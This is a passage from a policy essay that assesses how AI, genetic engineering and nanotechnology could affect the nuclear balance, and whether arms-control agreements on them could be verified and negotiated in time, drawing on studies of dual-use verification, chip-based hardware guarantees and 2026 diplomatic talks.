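This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it gives no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence. But the percentages correspond to only about four people who finished with AI and five without, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Allowing for chance, the true effect of AI on the success rate could be anywhere from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though this might have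 been luck.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it cannot settle how much 2026 models help novices, and no comparable laboratory trial has yet tested that. On AISI's Zero Energy range, one company's model failed every attempt, and its next major version succeeded in every attempt. Progress in biology may be slower, since a model cannot hold a pipette or see every mistake, but the 2025 result does not rule out a similar jump. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be better able to use good advice and spot bad advice.

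For now, the main evidence on newer models comes from the companies that make them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Since 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading models as highly capable in biology, which it defines as meaning that they could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat. It did so as a precaution and did not claim to have proved that the models could do this.

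AI companies know their models better than anyone and can test them without safeguards. But they also decide what counts as dangerous, and they could lose sales if they find a danger. Anthropic's judgement is more informative than a general warning because Anthropic specifies who would benefit. If the main beneficiaries are well-resourced groups, AI may be strengthening state programmes before it enables a lone novice to make a weapon, the reverse of what Joy expected.

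### Genetic engineering: whether anyone could deter an attack

A state that is hit by a missile usually knows who sent it. The political scientist Biberman argues in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that attacks with engineered pathogens would be nearly impossible to deter because they would be much harder to trace. An outbreak might look natural at first, and even if investigators found that the germ was engineered, they might not be able to tell who made it. Engineered pathogens could also take countless forms, so a defender could not prepare for each one. At least 69 laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens are operating, under construction or planned around the world.

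The Soviet record supports part of her argument. Meselson's team did not publish its explanation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak until 1994, fifteen years after it happened, although the source was a known military site. False accusations make attribution harder, because governments that have heard many of them may not believe a true one. Biberman notes that Russia accused the United States of planning to spread disease from Ukraine with migratory birds, and that Chinese officials suggested COVID-19 might have come from an American army laboratory.

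But an attacker does not need to be certain of discovery to be deterred. If punishment would do it a hundred times more harm than the attack would do it good, even a 1 percent chance of punishment is enough to cancel the expected gain. A victim who was only 1 percent sure of the culprit would not retaliate, though, so the attacker has to consider how likely it is that evidence will eventually convince the victim, including evidence from defectors, intercepted messages and spies. The defectors Pasechnik and Alibek exposed a programme that had stayed largely hidden for over a decade, and the next attacker could not be sure that its own scientists would keep quiet.

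Secrecy also limits what a state can achieve with a biological attack, because it cannot demand territory or concessions without revealing itself. If it attacks during a crisis, the victim has an obvious suspect. A contagious disease may spread back to the attacker's own population, and vaccinating that population first would be strong evidence against the attacker. Biberman acknowledges that experts long thought biological weapons inefficient and likely to harm their users. She thinks gene editing and AI are removing these disadvantages, but she gives no example of a weapon that lacks them.

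Germs also act too slowly to prevent a nuclear launch, since they take days to make people ill and a president can order a launch in minutes. An epidemic would not damage a missile silo or reach a submarine crew already at sea. An attacker could use a pathogen to weaken an army or an economy, and perhaps to kill millions of people, but not to disarm a nuclear power. Biberman's argument therefore gives a good reason to fear biological attacks that nobody can punish, but much less reason to think that they would let one nuclear power defeat another.

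### Nanotechnology: existing weapons and nuclear design

Armed forces already use nanotechnology in coatings, explosives, sensors and especially computer chips, which contain structures tens of nanometres across. Chips have probably changed war more than the other uses combined, but people usually attribute that change to electronics or AI. None of these uses has made a second-strike force obsolete.

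The physicist Gsponer (2002) argued in *From the Lab to the Battlefield?* that nanotechnology's most important military effects would come from improvements to nuclear weapons. He traced much of the field to nuclear weapons laboratories, which needed tiny, tough parts for locks and triggers. He expected better materials and electronics to make warheads smaller, safer and easier to use. His examples are often closer to microscale engineering than to nanotechnology proper. For instance, the 50-micrometre gears he mentions in one safety lock are 500 times larger than the upper limit of the nanoscale.

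Gsponer also warned of "fourth-generation" nuclear weapons. Such a weapon would weigh a few kilograms and use something other than an atomic bomb, such as a powerful laser, to start a small fusion reaction. It would explode with the force of a fraction of a ton to many tens of tons of TNT and produce very little fallout. Even at 50 tons it would be 300 times weaker than the Hiroshima bomb, so it could not replace existing arsenals. Gsponer feared that it would blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and that governments would find it easier to use.

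Part of Gsponer's forecast has come true. He expected controlled fusion explosions in the laboratory within 10 to 15 years, and they took 20. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. The pellet released about as much energy as three quarters of a kilogram of TNT, and later shots have released more. But the lasers fill a building the size of three football fields, and no country has shown anything like the portable weapon Gsponer described. Nanotechnology helps to make the pellets precisely, but it does not obviously help to make the facility smaller.

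### Nanotechnology: the dispute over assemblers

Gubrud's fears depend on molecular manufacturing, which would need a machine that Drexler called an assembler. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued from 2001 that such machines were impossible. He and Drexler debated the question in print until the end of 2003.

Assemblers would have to copy themselves to be more than laboratory instruments, because a single one would work too slowly. An assembler that placed a million atoms a second, as Drexler proposed, would need about 19 billion years to build 12 grams of carbon. If it and its copies could each copy themselves every fifteen minutes, as in Gubrud's example, there would be enough assemblers after 15 hours to do the same job in about half a second.

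Smalley raised two objections:

- **Fat fingers.** Chemical reactions depend on the positions of many nearby atoms. A machine would need many fingers to control them all, and since the fingers are made of atoms too, they would not fit.
- **Sticky fingers.** Atoms would bond to the fingers that held them, so the machine often could not let go in the right place.

Drexler and his colleagues replied that he had attacked a design nobody had proposed. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine could hold one still and bring the other to it on a single tip. They also pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from smaller molecules in a set order. If both problems were fundamental, they argued, ribosomes could not work either.

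Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that the known examples work in water. Living things cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal that way. He asked what chemistry would let Drexler's machines make these materials, and Drexler answered that controlling position mechanically would be enough, without water or enzymes.

Each of them had a good point. The ribosome disproves the claim that no molecular machine can assemble things precisely, but it does not show that a machine can build computers or weapons from hard materials. Smalley showed that some designs would fail without proving that all of them must. Only experiments could settle the matter, and there have been some since:

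- In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others in their place, by mechanical contact alone.
- In 2025, a team described an "inverted" scanning tunnelling microscope, in which specially designed molecules on a surface repeatedly pulled single hydrogen atoms from the microscope's probe.
- In December 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit processor, a small quantum computer, made by positioning phosphorus atoms in silicon with near-atomic precision.

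These experiments make Smalley's strongest claims harder to defend, because they show that a mechanical tip can control some reactions one atom at a time. They are still far from manufacturing, because each needs a large laboratory instrument and produces a tiny structure from a few materials.

Nobody has publicly shown a self-replicating molecular assembler. The closest results are devices that researchers have folded from DNA, which can assemble copies of themselves. These devices need ready-made pieces and the right laboratory conditions, so they could not reproduce in the wild or build an arsenal. Gubrud's scenario remains a projection nearly thirty years after he published it.

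AI may have sped up part of the work toward molecular machines. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers might begin with designed proteins and use them to build better machines. Designing a protein with a chosen shape was then almost impossible. AI programs can now propose many such proteins in a day, and some work as enzymes when chemists make them. This is progress on the parts of a protein machine, but such a machine would face Smalley's objection about water and hard materials.

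Progress in materials is less certain. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Even with a good list of materials, researchers would still need to learn how to build a machine from them, let alone one that copies itself. AI has made the early steps easier, but nobody can say what fraction of the work this saves, because nobody knows how many steps remain.

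### Ranking the evidence

Of the three technologies, AI has the strongest evidence that it can affect the military balance today. It has quickly become better at attacking computer networks, as repeated tests with clear results show, and armed forces already use it to choose targets in war. The evidence is weaker for targets closer to nuclear forces. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on simulated companies, but attacks on nuclear command and the discovery of missile submarines are still projections, and the best recent study of submarines is evidence against the projection that they will be found.

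Genetic engineering ranks second. It has been proven to make germs more effective as weapons, and the Soviet Union built a large secret programme partly on that basis. The evidence that AI now makes such weapons easy to obtain is mixed and partly out of date, and there is hardly any evidence that they could change the balance between nuclear powers. Genetic engineering might well rank first if the technologies were compared by how many people they could kill without a war between states.

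Nanotechnology ranks third because its existing military uses, though well documented, mostly improve familiar weapons, and its revolutionary form depends on self-copying assemblers, which nobody has built. One convincing demonstration of such assemblers would change this ranking immediately. Sustained tracking of a missile submarine at sea would affect the military balance sooner, because armed forces already have the weapons to attack a submarine they can track.

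## Whether new agreements could be checked and concluded in time

A working molecular assembler, or a reliable way to track missile submarines, would be less dangerous if governments could quickly agree on limits and verify that their rivals were keeping them. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 partly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of catching the other cheating. But about twenty years later, most countries began to accept regular inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. Whether similar inspections could work for AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology depends on how much these technologies resemble nuclear material and how much time governments have to reach an agreement.

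### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

Almost every technology is dual use, so dual use alone can't explain why arms control works for some weapons and fails for others. In 1922, countries that also built cargo ships agreed to limit their battleships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology matter more.

The first factor is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a military drone may look just like one from a shop. Distinguishability also depends on whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production line, whether armed forces keep theirs in different places, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other.

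The second feature is integration, or how many other activities depend on the technology. Nuclear reactors have a few specialised uses at a small number of sites, whereas aircraft have hundreds of uses. A country that lets foreigners look closely at its aircraft factories therefore reveals a great deal about its economy and armed forces.

If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, the parties to an agreement need a close look to detect cheating, which usually means sending inspectors inside buildings. If the technology is widespread, a close look reveals other secrets. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed models also learns how the country makes its other drones and which factories to bomb in a war.

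When cheating is hard to detect but inspectors would learn little beyond whether a state is cheating, states can usually allow intrusive inspections. When inspections would reveal too much but cheating is easy to detect, they can usually rely on spy satellites instead. If detection and disclosure are both problems, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

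### The test on 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform, 24 in all. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and used histories of failed negotiations to find the agreements that never happened. Some technologies changed over time, so they counted 29 episodes.

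| Military use | Civilian and military spread | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Narrow | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles from the 1970s and on weapons in orbit in 1967 |
| Hard to recognise | Narrow | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to recognise | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
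| Hard to recognise | Wide | 5 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification |

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one row to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and SALT I followed. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe found that American intelligence analysts mostly credited the visible differences between missiles and space rockets in their reports.

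In space, by contrast, new technology made agreements harder to check. The 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections, because American officials expected to recognise such weapons from a distance. A few years later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and companies had come to depend on satellites. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much. The same two governments agreed on intrusive missile inspections in 1987, so bad relations can't fully explain why the space talks failed.

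One weakness of the test is that two of the four rows predict only "modest" prospects, which almost any mixture of success and failure would fit. The ratings also depend on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology as narrow because only specialised military units handled the weapons, even though the chemical industry is widespread. Specialised units handled biological weapons too, yet Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953, the year scientists worked out the structure of DNA, in the dead zone. If they had rated the two alike, the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would suggest that inspections were also possible for biological weapons.

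### Nuclear material and the three newer technologies compared

| Technology | Can outsiders recognise military use? | How widely is it used? | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Hardly, since one plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Narrowly | States can accept intrusive inspections |
| AI | Hardly, since the difference may lie only in the software | Widely, and increasingly so | Dead zone |
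| Genetic engineering | Hardly, since vaccines and weapons need similar equipment | Widely in medicine, farming and industry | Dead zone |
| Nanotechnology | Rarely | Widely, above all in computer chips | Probably dead zone |

Only the nuclear and biological ratings are based on past negotiations. Vaynman and Volpe's rating of AI is a prediction, and they leave out most nanotechnology because their list excludes components and means of production. They say most of what they excluded would count as hard to recognise and widely used. Molecular manufacturing would be an extreme case, since owning a machine that could build almost anything would not show what its owner intended. Nobody has built such a machine, so any rating of molecular manufacturing is a guess.

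### Uranium and plutonium

Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs a minimum amount of a rare material that is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a first bomb might take 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material there, seal containers, install cameras, and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

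A government could cheat by skimming material from a declared plant, by building a secret one, or by making the material openly and then leaving the treaty, as North Korea did. Skimming is hardest to rule out at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, inspectors could miss 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's figure. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

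The inspections also revealed few of a state's secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this concern was limited to the civilian nuclear industry, and the officials saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

### AI chips and data centres

AI models are far easier to copy than advanced chips are to make, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Most plans for checking compliance with AI agreements therefore begin with the chips. Inspectors could count them and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. They could not learn from this what the chips were doing, because a computer designing weapons looks much like one designing medicines. Inspectors who could read the software would find out, but they would also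 see some of the inspected country's most valuable secrets.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore a way round this in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, would confirm agreed facts about what the chip had done, such as the size of a training run, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A rival could then check compliance without seeing the software. If this worked, it would undermine the reasoning behind the dead zone, which assumes that states can learn more about each other's compliance only by revealing more about themselves.

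Rivals would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie think current commercial designs are probably not secure enough, and suggest that governments could design a new one together. If they couldn't cooperate on that, each bloc could make its own version, and every device would contain both and lock itself if the two gave different results. Cameras and staff from each bloc would watch the manufacturing, and testers would exhaustively examine one in every thousand finished devices.

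If someone slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

These figures assume that testers always recognise a compromised device. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall to 39 percent. Even so, sampling would be a strong defence against a government trying to train a large model in secret, because the government would need thousands of compromised chips. Sampling would do almost nothing to stop theft, since, as Aarne and Petrie note, a single compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out of the system.

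A government could also make chips without the extra processor, stockpile older ones, or move approved chips to a hidden site and tamper with them there. To counter this, Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of factories, chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it. They accept that small amounts of computing power would escape oversight, but think this matters little because the most powerful models need so much. Their argument is stronger for training a model than for using one, which takes far fewer chips. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given ability, so a limit that was effective when an agreement was signed might be much less effective three years later.

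### DNA orders and laboratories

The easiest check in biology is to screen DNA orders, which can cover both the customer and the sequence. People determined to avoid screening could make the DNA themselves or look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and a list of dangerous sequences can omit dangers nobody has thought of. Screening is still worthwhile because it stops careless and inexperienced people. But it matters little for agreements between states, because a government that wanted a biological weapon would use its own laboratories.

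Inspecting laboratories is harder than inspecting nuclear plants, mainly because germs multiply. Inspectors who have accounted for all of a country's plutonium can work out how many bombs it could make, but they learn little from counting the vials in a freezer, since one vial can grow into a large stock. Staff can also destroy germs quickly before a visit, and many germs that could be used as weapons are also used legitimately in vaccine research.

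Inspectors can still succeed if they have enough access. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrients that bacteria feed on, than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. But getting that admission took four years of some of the most intrusive inspections ever, in a country that had just lost a war and could not easily refuse them.

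States that have not lost a war have refused inspections. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its representative said that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put biodefence and business secrets at risk. These objections are almost exactly what Vaynman and Volpe would predict for a technology in the dead zone, although a government that disliked the protocol for other reasons might have said the same.

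### Nanotechnology, if there is anything to inspect

There is no nanotechnology weapon that inspectors could count. The most visible sites are chip factories, which make the same products for phones and missiles. Thousands of university and company laboratories also work on nanotechnology, and they have little in common except powerful microscopes. An agreement could ignore the laboratories and ban particular products, such as armed robots below a certain size. But smaller robots would be easier to hide, so verification would be weakest for the weapons that states most wanted to ban.

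Self-copying machines would be even harder to check for. An inspection system can usually miss a little and still work, because a kilogram of uranium, for example, is not enough to make a bomb. If a machine could copy itself every fifteen minutes, as in Gubrud's example, inspectors who overlooked one could face more than 16 million six hours later, provided the machines had enough raw material. Merkle's Broadcast Architecture would help, because inspectors could examine the central server that sends the machines their instructions. But it would help only with machines built to that design, and a government that planned to cheat would not use it.

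### Rules about behaviour

If inspectors can't count a capability, governments can try to restrict its use. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this for AI and other technologies in the dead zone, since the effects of an action are often visible even when the preparations are not. They admit that a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

*A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) sets out steps towards such rules. Scientists and former officials from rival countries would meet first, and then governments would discuss each other's concerns. Next, states could restrain themselves unilaterally in the hope that others would follow. They would negotiate pledges only after that, and eventually treaties. An early pledge might forbid cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Klare takes this idea from the arms control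 scholar James Acton, who says the pledge couldn't be verified in the usual sense but would be "enforceable", because a state that found an intruder in its systems could retaliate.

Checking a pledge to stay out of a rival's nuclear networks relies on the victim finding the intruder, knowing who sent it, and correctly guessing its purpose, since the same break-in could serve for spying or sabotage. The pledge would probably do most good in a crisis, when it would at least give a government a reason to call off its own hackers. Klare's sequence of steps is sensible but slow. Six years after he published it in December 2020, China, Russia and the United States were still on the early steps.

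### How long treaties take

| Negotiation | From the start of talks to signature | Length | Four-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | May 2009 to April 2010 | 11 months | about 3 |
| SALT I | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2½ years | 7½ |
| Partial test ban | October 1958 to August 1963 | almost 5 years | about 14 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 to December 1987 | 6 years | 18 |
| START | June 1982 to July 1991 | 9 years | 27 |
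| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 to January 1993 | almost 13 years | about 38 |

New START was negotiated quickly because both sides already knew from the earlier treaty how to count and inspect the weapons. The partial test ban took almost five years because the superpowers wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow for underground ones. Once they left underground tests out, negotiators in Moscow finished in less than two weeks. Both cases suggest that agreeing on verification takes up much of the negotiating time, which is discouraging for agreements on technologies that are harder to verify than missiles.

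Governments can also save time by going ahead without the states that object. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and they signed it fourteen months later without China, Russia or the United States.

The last column of the table matters because AI has been improving quickly. Researchers often measure this progress by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. In 2026 AISI and Anthropic both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year negotiation, a 64-fold increase. If AI could do one-hour tasks when the talks began, it could do 64-hour tasks, or about eight days of office work, when they ended.

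The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, but only fourfold if it doubled every year. The trend also shouldn't be extended very far. Doubling every four months for as long as the START talks lasted would mean 27 doublings, which would turn a one-hour task into one that takes about 15,000 years.

Even if the factor of 64 is right, it describes how AI performs in tests and is a poor measure of military power. Most of the tests involve software and similar computer work, and a model passes if it succeeds some fraction of the time, which may not be reliable enough for a weapon. An army also has to build things, train people and change its plans, and none of this speeds up 64-fold because a model has improved. Military power is also relative, so if two rivals both improved by a factor of 64, neither would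 have gained on the other by this measure.

The arithmetic does show that the terms of an agreement could become badly outdated. If a treaty listed dangerous AI abilities at the start of two years of talks, by the end it might describe systems that anyone could download. Slower technological change can cause the same problem. The United States deployed its first missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, while the SALT I negotiators were still meeting.

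In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), Trager concludes that governments need standing institutions that can respond to new technologies, so that diplomats don't have to start over each time. Aarne and Petrie similarly expect states to keep renegotiating the thresholds in any agreement on chips. A standing institution would save the months that negotiators spend on procedure and on learning the subject. It would save less time when powerful states disagree about substance, because the disagreement would continue inside the institution.

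### Where the talks stand at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Trager notes that in December 2021, after eight years of talks, they could barely agree to ten more days. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November instead gave experts two more years to draft an "instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

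Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Brazil's ambassador complained, rightly, that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, but the votes suggest that the main obstacle is opposition from a few of the states with the most advanced weapons. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. This majority could follow the example of the landmine campaign and sign a treaty without the opponents. The treaty might influence them over time, but it would not at first restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons.

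Work on the Biological Weapons Convention has made less visible progress. In December 2022 its members set up a working group to consider how to strengthen the convention, including by adding the verification it lacks, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the convention, but did not explain what the system would examine. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes discussions about scientific advice and practical tools. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) calls for any new measures to cover threats from AI and threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as human disease. *Biological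 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026) argues that the convention's future depends on prevention advancing as fast as biology does.

Even disease agreements unrelated to weapons take years. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the part on sharing dangerous germs and their genetic data in return for access to vaccines. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not settled that part and negotiators now hope to finish by May 2027.

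The United States and China have moved faster, but towards a much looser arrangement that does not limit what either side may build. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

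Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on the need to define which decisions humans must keep. Without such a definition, each government can decide what counts as major. The incident channel may be more useful because it does not depend on verification. A government that has lost control of an AI system has its own reasons to warn a rival that might mistake the accident for an attack.

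### The case for an AI détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls on the two countries to aim much higher, for a détente built on AI arms control, like the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. He compares the American lead after Claude Mythos Preview appeared with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

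He argues that this lead endangers both countries. China has reason to fear a cyberattack it could not stop, and the fear grows the longer it waits. It might therefore act first by taking control of Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. It could begin without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to fight over them. This is the logic of preventive war, with China as state A.

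Ferguson also thinks the United States can't sustain an open-ended race. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and the war with Iran used up weapons that will take many months to replace. He wants the two countries, which together dominate advanced AI, to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading to others, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Both would benefit, since criminals and terrorists could turn such models against either of them.

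Ferguson anticipates the objection that China might behave like the Soviet Union, which would not seriously discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States. He answers that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

But an agreement protects a vulnerable state only if that state can check it. In the 1970s Soviet satellites could count American missile silos. China has no comparable way to count American models or see what they are for, so it could sign the agreement and still face the attack it feared. Vaynman and Volpe argue that an agreement on technologies in the dead zone might fail even between equals who both wanted it. It would also be odd for China to join the club, because it would be promising to keep others from something it still lacked. The nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised already had the bomb, whereas by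 Ferguson's own account China did not yet have a model like Mythos. China's obvious course would be to catch up first.

Hardware guarantees might eventually meet this objection, and they would also provide some of the knowledge of rival projects that a policy of mutual sabotage such as MAIM requires. But they are unlikely to be ready in time for the models Ferguson has in mind. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, or by October 2027 at the latest, counting from April 2026. Talks that began when his paper appeared in June 2026 and lasted as long as SALT I would end in December 2028. Governments can still lock up uranium after a treaty takes effect, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The agreement would have to cover models not yet built when the talks began.

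## Assessing the three technologies together

Diplomats who want limits on AI have to decide whether to negotiate about genetic engineering and nanotechnology too. Separate agreements could miss dangers that arise only when someone combines the technologies, but a single agreement on all three might be too vague to enforce. Analysts can inform that choice by assessing the three together, which means asking the same questions about each technology, recording how good the evidence is, and then looking for links between them.

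### Altmann's questions for preventive arms control

Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control*, judged military uses of nanotechnology by ten criteria, drawing on work by Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling. The criteria fall into three groups, which amount to these questions:

- Would the technology endanger arms control treaties, break the laws of war, or help someone make weapons of mass destruction?
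- Would it make a first strike more tempting, start an arms race, or spread to more countries and groups?
- Would it harm people, the environment, political life or infrastructure outside war?

Researchers would first study what the technology could do and how armed forces might use it, then apply the criteria, and finally design limits and ways to verify compliance.

Altmann's answers are most useful when they are specific. The convention against anti-personnel mines defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground that explodes when a person comes close. A tiny armed robot that moved towards its victims could cause the same harm without fitting the definition. Guns without metal parts would be hard for inspectors to find with metal detectors or X-ray machines. On the laws of war, he doubts that an autonomous weapon could recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender or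 is too badly wounded to fight.

In crises, Altmann worries most about surprise. A state could hide very small robots in a rival's command posts long before a war. If the rival found one, it could not easily tell whether it was meant to spy or attack, and might assume an attack. In his 2020 paper, Altmann describes a similar danger from two fleets of autonomous weapons that patrol close to each other. Their missiles would need only seconds to arrive, so each side would program its fleet to fire at the first sign of attack. A false alarm could then start what he calls a "flash war" before any officer understood what was happening.

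The questions about society cover dangers that a purely military study would leave out. For example, if armies gave soldiers implants to speed up their reactions, the practice might spread to civilian life before the public had debated it.

The method also has weaknesses. The ten criteria have no weights, so a technology that does slight harm under six of them can look worse than one that does severe harm under two. Altmann's 2005 report lists only the negative findings. *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann 2006) adds that some uses, such as sensors for biological agents, could improve protection against terrorists or help inspectors check treaties. The assessments also depend on forecasts, so they need regular updating. By 2017, about a third of the book's rough dates for military applications had proved right, and the others had slipped by five to ten years.

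### Four more questions, and one table

Altmann's criteria give little indication of whether a government could act on the answers in time. To judge that, it also helps to ask how fast the technology is changing, how many actors can use it, whether it favours attack or defence, and how easily states could verify limits on it.

The number of capable actors affects how long a lead lasts. Zeng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*, contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments developed in secret, with railways, which civilian industry spread across Europe. In 1870 Prussia had nine railway lines to the front and France had four. By 1913 France had sixteen and Germany thirteen. Zeng expects AI to resemble railways, with early advantages that fade as others catch up. This is plausible, but France lost the war of 1870 long before it caught up. One case of each kind is also too little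 evidence to judge how long AI's leaders would stay ahead.

Altmann listed possible countermeasures to nanotechnology weapons, from small missiles that shoot down approaching robots to guard robots inside a country's own equipment, but he could not predict which would work. He saw no sign that defence would dominate and concluded that pre-emptive attack would probably remain part of war. However, the lack of evidence that defence would dominate is only weak evidence that attack would have the advantage.

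A table comparing the technologies should also show how well supported each judgement is. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) called for every estimate of a global risk to be graded on three things: how well people understand the steps from present actions to disaster, how much data they have on those steps, and whether the estimate is a guess or a calculation. The table below uses a simpler scheme. "Shown" means that events, tests or established facts support the judgement, "argued" means that it rests on reasoning or projection, and "unknown" means that neither evidence nor reasoning gives a usable answer.

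| Question | Nuclear weapons | AI | Genetic engineering | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing treaties | Multiple warheads undercut SALT I (shown) | New software could give permitted machines forbidden abilities (argued) | Encouraged Soviet cheating on the BWC (shown) | Metal-free weapons could escape inspectors (argued) |
| Laws of war | Killed mostly civilians in 1945 (shown) | Autonomous weapons may not recognise civilians or surrender (argued) | Any use as a weapon would break a ban (shown) | Could cause worse wounds or allow more precise attacks (argued) |
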